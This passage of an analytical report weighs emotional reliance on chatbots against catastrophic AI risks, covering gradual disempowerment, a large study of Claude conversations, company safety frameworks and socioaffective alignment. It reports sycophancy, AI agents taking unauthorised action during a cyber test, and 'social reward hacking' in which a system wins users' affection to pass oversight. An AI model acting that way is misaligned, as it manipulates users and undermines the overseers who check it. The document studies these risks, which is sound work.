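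3. If AI does more of the work, the systems need people less, and people have less influence over them.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws.
6. Eventually people can no longer direct resources or affect important decisions, and might not even be able to secure the basics of life.

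Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and this reliance on labor gives workers the power to strike. A government that raised nearly all its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate those workers or listen to them. If people could never regain their influence, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody had intended it.

Companionship is a small part of this account. Kulveit and colleagues note that few people have easy access to unlimited affection and patience, and AI can supply both. If AI companions replaced many friends, partners and therapists, people would have less say in how their culture changed. The paper states that this is "not obviously bad in and of itself".

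But most of the argument would hold even if nobody grew fond of a chatbot, because it depends mainly on AI replacing human labour. Emotional reliance could make matters worse if attached users became less willing to oppose AI companies, or if people who spent their evenings with chatbots stopped joining unions, churches and political parties. Both are reasonable guesses that need testing.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes a different route to disaster, in which many smaller harms add up. As Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?*, these harms include manipulation by AI assistants, weaker security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. They gradually make society less able to recover from shocks, until a series of crises causes it to collapse. Emotional reliance would fit most naturally under manipulation. The scenario requires many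 separate harms to reinforce one another, though it doesn't require AI to replace most workers.

Jedlička objects that both accounts focus on processes that make things worse and neglect people's ability to resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The chatbot laws of 2026 are another example. Jedlička also expects some people to grow attached to AI in family life and close relationships, and others to rebel against it.

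These examples show that people can resist what a technology does to them. But Hollywood writers had leverage when they went on strike because studios needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers no longer need workers. Past resistance is therefore a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect that people could reverse it late in the process.

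### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude show

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of whether chatbots weaken individual users' control over their own lives. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical tasks, and a more capable one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

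The researchers looked for conversations with the potential to disempower someone in three ways. The severe rates come from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, a summary of the study:

| What the chatbot could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | It confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Judgments about values | The user trusts only its moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
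| Actions | The user leaves decisions in many parts of life to it | 1 in 6,000 |

Even low rates can affect many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer than these figures, which measure only the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million), users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018% (about 270), they had done something that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it. The researchers recorded the phrase "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

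The potential for disempowerment was greatest in personal conversations. It was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Many strongly attached users treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist or as a romantic partner.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, but they rated these conversations much lower when they had already acted against their values. People may therefore like this kind of help until they see the consequences, which immediate ratings mostly don't reflect.

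In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with at least moderate potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or a different group of users may have started rating their conversations.

The severity ratings are less precise than they look. The researchers report that the AI model's ratings were within one level of the human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated a mild case as moderate would still count as agreeing. The study also assessed each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect someone gradually relying on a chatbot for more of their life.

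There is a bigger gap between these findings and a catastrophe. A man who lets Claude write his breakup message may have lost some control over his relationship, but he still has his vote and his job. The researchers suggest a possible connection through work. If people who let AI make their judgments are more productive than people who think for themselves, employers may favour them, and human values would then have less influence on what gets made. The researchers didn't test this, and they acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen without much disempowerment of individual users.

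People can also gain control over their own lives while losing influence over society. Many heavy users interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) felt AI had made them more capable, but few felt they had more power in society. One man called AI's help with data analysis a "bright light of relief", but he worried about losing his mental agility and had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. A German actor and support worker described "a feeling of powerlessness" about AI's effect on society. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that growing prosperity could hide a loss of influence, but feeling powerless doesn't show that someone has lost any power.

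One expert in Saeri and colleagues' survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from the loss of human agency at 10% if efforts to reduce the risk continued as usual, citing gradual disempowerment and the permanent entrenchment of today's values. With practical safeguards, the same expert put it at 5%. These are one person's estimates for the loss of human agency in general, so they don't establish whether emotional reliance could contribute to a catastrophe.

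The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the idea that individual losses of autonomy could build up into wider social harm "highly speculative", and notes that researchers lack methods for measuring such effects. That description is fair, since this link has the most developed theory of the four but the least evidence. Even an early step is unproven. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports that researchers haven't established that humanlike design causes people to keep handing their thinking over to AI. Researchers could start by following new users of companion chatbots for several years to see whether those who become attached vote less, leave more groups or hand over more decisions than similar people who don't become attached.

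## How the disagreement shapes research and safety testing

Nobody has settled how emotional reliance ranks against catastrophic risks, but companies, governments and funders in effect rank the two whenever they decide what to test and fund. So far most have put catastrophic risks first, while giving some attention to emotional reliance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts biological weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Emotional dependence is under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy that also covers people who lose skills or trust automated advice too readily.

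The review's 2026 edition still covers emotional dependence, even though it narrowed its focus to risks from the most capable AI. The 2025 edition had also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. According to the 2026 section on autonomy, AI companions have spread quickly since the previous edition, and some now have tens of millions of users. The continued coverage is slight evidence against the idea that attention to catastrophic risks always draws attention away from emotional reliance.

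The classification may still affect how people try to reduce the risk. Bengio and colleagues describe layering independent safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, but they expect this to help less with systemic risks. The remedies they list for risks to autonomy include drills to check whether employees rely too much on AI, and lessons in using AI well. None is specifically for emotional dependence. They call the evidence on companions mixed and say researchers' limited access to real conversations is a major gap.

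### What a safety threshold triggers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model passes a threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI's ability to speed up AI research. Google's also covers harmful manipulation, and Nvidia's covers persuasion.

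OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each capability it tracks. In biology, a model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if, for example, it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards even while developing the model, and must halt development until it has specified them.

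The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI made the catastrophe-first argument company policy by setting the bar this high, so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". It handles lesser harms through other rules and tests, so it isn't necessarily neglecting a risk that the framework leaves out.

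To decide which capabilities to track, OpenAI uses five criteria. It hasn't published a verdict on emotional reliance, but a rough one is possible:

| Criterion | Does emotional reliance meet it? |
|---|---|
| There is a plausible path to severe harm | Possibly, through suicides |
| Tests of the model can measure the danger | Partly, since much of the harm depends on the user |
| The harm would be severe | Unknown |
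| The harm was not possible with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful, except in scale, since people already relied on Replika |
| The harm is immediate or beyond remedy | Mostly not |

Even a small effect on suicide could meet the bar for severity, because so many people use chatbots. At the suicide rate used earlier, about 120,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised the rate by 2%, another 2,400 people a year would die, which would count as severe harm. Nobody knows whether chatbots raise or lower the rate, and emotional reliance might explain only part of any increase.

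Emotional reliance fits the last criterion least well. It usually builds over weeks or months, and OpenAI can change the chatbot in the meantime. It makes sense to prepare most carefully for harms that leave no time to react. But a slow harm to millions of people can do more total damage than a sudden harm to thousands, and a rule that prioritises sudden harms could miss it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closer to covering emotional reliance. Its manipulation threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and could reasonably cause severe harm as a result. If tests suggest that a model is close to the threshold, Google assesses the danger and plans a response. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, Google must add safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk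 is acceptable.

Google calls this threshold exploratory and treats manipulation as a form of misuse, meaning someone using the model to do harm. The threshold might therefore cover a hostile government that used a chatbot to win over a laboratory technician, but it would not cover a widower who stops seeing his friends because he prefers talking to Gemini, since nobody is misusing the model. Google's lower tier of thresholds, for harm that is significant but not severe, doesn't include manipulation. Google also argues against very costly security measures for manipulative models, partly because the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself.

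### What OpenAI dropped and what it added

In 2023 OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks to track in the trial version of its framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and a model's ability to act by itself. It removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, saying it would deal with that risk through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

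Fortune (2025) reported that some experts welcomed the revision's clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the removal of persuasion. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't even put it on the list of risks that it studies but doesn't yet track. He also quoted OpenAI's assurance that it was still studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being.

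OpenAI's revision removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks, which had never included emotional reliance. Persuasion and emotional reliance can each occur without the other. Ten days after the revision, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. A persuasion category probably wouldn't have stopped the release, since praising a bad business idea falls far short of mass harm. But it might have given OpenAI a reason to test how much more influence a chatbot has over people who are attached to it, which researchers have hardly studied.

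That October, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. The test checks whether a model's replies break OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence or attachment. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models weren't handling well.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, a safety report from November 2025, shows that the two new models did slightly worse on the emotional reliance test than the versions they replaced. OpenAI had also tried them with some of its users before the full launch. In those conversations, GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI had made more conversational, seemed to do worse, though the difference could have been chance.

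OpenAI released both models and said it was investigating. This was defensible because the decline was small and GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5. But the report gives no score that would have stopped the release. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for stopping a launch, and outsiders can't judge whether it is keeping that promise unless they know how bad a fault has to be to count.

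A dangerous result triggers a fixed response from an AI company if the risk has a set threshold; otherwise the company decides what to do. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first of the company's models to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI encrypted stored copies of the model, monitored all its internal work with tools and paused any internal work that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI's safety report for Astra also lists emotional reliance as one of six subjects in tests for users under 18, but a poor score there wouldn't trigger a fixed response. Astra's scores improved on all six, so the comparison isn't evidence that OpenAI ignored a known problem.

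OpenAI has put manipulation back into its published rules because of new laws in California and the European Union. In May 2026, it announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets those laws' requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI still bases its approach to the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework, so the addition doesn't mean it has changed its own ranking of risks.

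In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company could publish a minimum score for emotional reliance at the same time, even if it keeps that score outside the framework. A model that scored below the minimum wouldn't need the precautions OpenAI takes against cyberattacks. OpenAI could delay the launch or send emotional conversations to an older model that scored better.

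### Who does the research

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI can help to make weapons and also studies emotional reliance on chatbots. Among AI's effects on society, it looks for those closely tied to what AI can do and leaves out more diffuse ones, such as damage to the environment. It includes emotional dependence by that standard, and studies it through surveys, online discussions and randomized trials. This research provides some of the best evidence on emotional reliance, including the trial that varied a chatbot's warmth.

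Emotional reliance still seems to be a small part of AISI's work. Between January and late October 2026, AISI published two blog posts under the label "Human Influence", one about whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked and the other about how a question's wording affects sycophancy. In the same period, it published at least eight posts about the use of AI in cyberattacks or in defending against them.

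The number of blog posts is a crude measure, because a month-long trial with thousands of people may produce only one. The institute also had an urgent reason to concentrate on control, because AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests in 2026.

AISI's funding programmes favour similar priorities. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects in its Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI do what people intend. Contributions from several partners had brought the total to £27 million. An earlier programme on AI's wider effects on society made 20 awards, with a limit of £200,000 each, so it would have cost at most £4 million. Neither sum measures how much goes to research on emotional reliance. An alignment project might help by reducing sycophancy, for example, while a grant from the earlier programme might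 go to research on fraud instead.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, partly funded by the US National Science Foundation, are studying how people become attached to general-purpose chatbots. Private conversations are hard to obtain, so the team is reading court documents from cases in which a chatbot allegedly caused harm, Lindahl reports. It is also developing simulated conversations between chatbots and AI systems that act as users. Developers might eventually use these simulations to test a model before releasing it.

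Court documents and simulations can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Court documents describe real people, but only in cases that ended badly enough for someone to sue, and each side chooses what to emphasise. Simulations can cover thousands of ordinary relationships, and researchers can rerun them with a warmer or colder chatbot. But they can't show whether a real person would neglect friends or lose sleep. For example, a simulation may show that a chatbot starts to discourage goodbyes after 200 messages, but not whether a lonely person would stay.

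The team could test its simulations against a completed trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, by having simulated users talk to the trial's warm and cold chatbots and checking whether their responses match the results. People in the trial became most attached at a moderate level of warmth. If the simulated users kept becoming more attached as the chatbot got warmer, developers would have reason not to rely on the simulations.

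### Testing a model or following its users

Researchers can learn a lot about whether a model could help someone make a virus by testing the model alone. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 280 difficult biology questions that it can put to each new model, and it can compare the answers with those of people who have doctorates. Developers sometimes give the institute access before a model's release. But to find out whether a woman who talks to a model every night will still be seeing her sister months later, researchers need to study people over time.

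Research on catastrophic risks can also require human volunteers. The institute found that non-experts with AI help had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. Such a study can measure success as soon as the volunteers finish the task, whereas emotional dependence may not appear until long after a person's first conversation with a chatbot.

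A company may replace a model before researchers finish studying it. OpenAI updated the August 2025 version of GPT-5 after 49 days and released GPT-5.1 after another 40. A four-week trial with a follow-up a month later would have taken longer than either version lasted. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying a feature that many models share, such as warmth or memory, instead of a particular product. Companies could also keep an old version running for a randomly chosen group of users and compare them with people who get the new one.

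Companies try to make their quick tests resemble long relationships. OpenAI typically uses very long conversations in which earlier models have already given bad replies, and checks what the new model does next. This is a useful test of whether a model can recover from a bad start, but it doesn't show how often ordinary conversations reach that point or what happens to the user afterwards.

Trying a model on real users before its full launch gives a better idea of how common the problem is, but bad replies are so rare that a small trial can miss a serious increase. Suppose they occur in one in 10,000 conversations with the old model and are 50% more common with the new one. In 100,000 conversations with each, the old model would give about 10 bad replies and the new one about 15, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI would need nearly 800,000 conversations with each model to have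 an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with more than a billion weekly users can collect that many, but a university usually can't.

Access to data is therefore a bigger obstacle for research on emotional reliance than for tests of what a model knows. Researchers could ask people to donate their conversations, but people with unusually good or bad experiences may be the most willing. It would be better for companies to let outside researchers design the analysis, run it on the company's computers and publish only the totals. A company could also ask a random sample of users about sleep, friendships and failed attempts to cut down and, with their consent, link the answers to their chats. The outside evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 would be well placed to check such studies, if their agreements let them examine effects on users as well as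 the models.

Research on one kind of risk can also produce methods for studying the other. To test manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to an AI system explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI system without that instruction, or a comparison group without AI. The researchers measured people's attitudes before and after, then observed their behavior. Google ties this work to its threshold for severe harm, but the same design could show whether people who have talked to a warm chatbot for a month are easier to influence than people who have just started using it.

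OpenAI's "safety summaries" of risks that build up over time currently cover only self-harm and harm to others. When OpenAI discussed where else it might use them, it gave biology and cybersecurity as examples, so a method developed partly to protect distressed users may also help prevent a catastrophe. Its examples did not include emotional reliance, which also builds up gradually.

### Socioaffective alignment

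Some researchers think the two concerns belong in one programme, which Kirk and others call socioaffective alignment. Bengio and colleagues explain that the term covers the way an AI system acts towards a user when the two share a setting and interact over a long time. In ordinary alignment work, researchers often take people's wishes as given and study whether a model fulfils them, but over a long relationship the model can change what a person wants.

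Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot when its user is satisfied. The chatbot can earn the reward by helping him make up with his brother, but also if he gradually comes to prefer the chatbot's company and stops caring about his brother. His ratings might be equally high in both cases. Kirk and colleagues define "social reward hacking" as the use of social and emotional cues to gain rewards at the expense of a person's long-term interests.

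People worried about present harms have reason to support this research because the brother has lost someone, and the user may have too. The research also matters for catastrophic risk, because developers depend on people to judge whether an AI system is behaving well and to correct it or switch it off if it isn't. A system that can win those people's affection or shift their standards could pass their checks without being safe. It could do this without planning to if training had rewarded whatever pleased them.

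Deciding which changes in a user are bad is difficult. A shy man may at first want only to be left alone, then find through a chatbot that he enjoys conversation and join a club. Researchers who judged this by his original wishes would count it as a failure, but if they used his later wishes, they would approve of almost any change he came to like, including complete dependence. They could ask him what he wants at both times and look at his sleep, work and friendships, but they would still have to decide how much each matters. A company that made those decisions for a billion people would have great power over how they live.

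Both camps could also doubt that the programme deserves their funding. Those who put catastrophic risks first could object that a chatbot that respects its user's friendships might still help that user make a virus. Those who put present harms first could object that companies already know how to remove manipulative replies to a user's goodbye, but have no reason to if it would lose them users. These are good arguments against treating socioaffective alignment as a substitute for safeguards against weapons or for regulation of companion apps.

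These arguments are weaker against a modest amount of research that either camp could use. One experiment could give people a warm or a cold chatbot for several months and then ask them to review its work, which would contain some deliberate mistakes. Researchers would record how many mistakes each group missed and any changes in loneliness and contact with friends. If people with the warm chatbot became lonelier and missed more of its mistakes, both camps would have a reason to want it changed.
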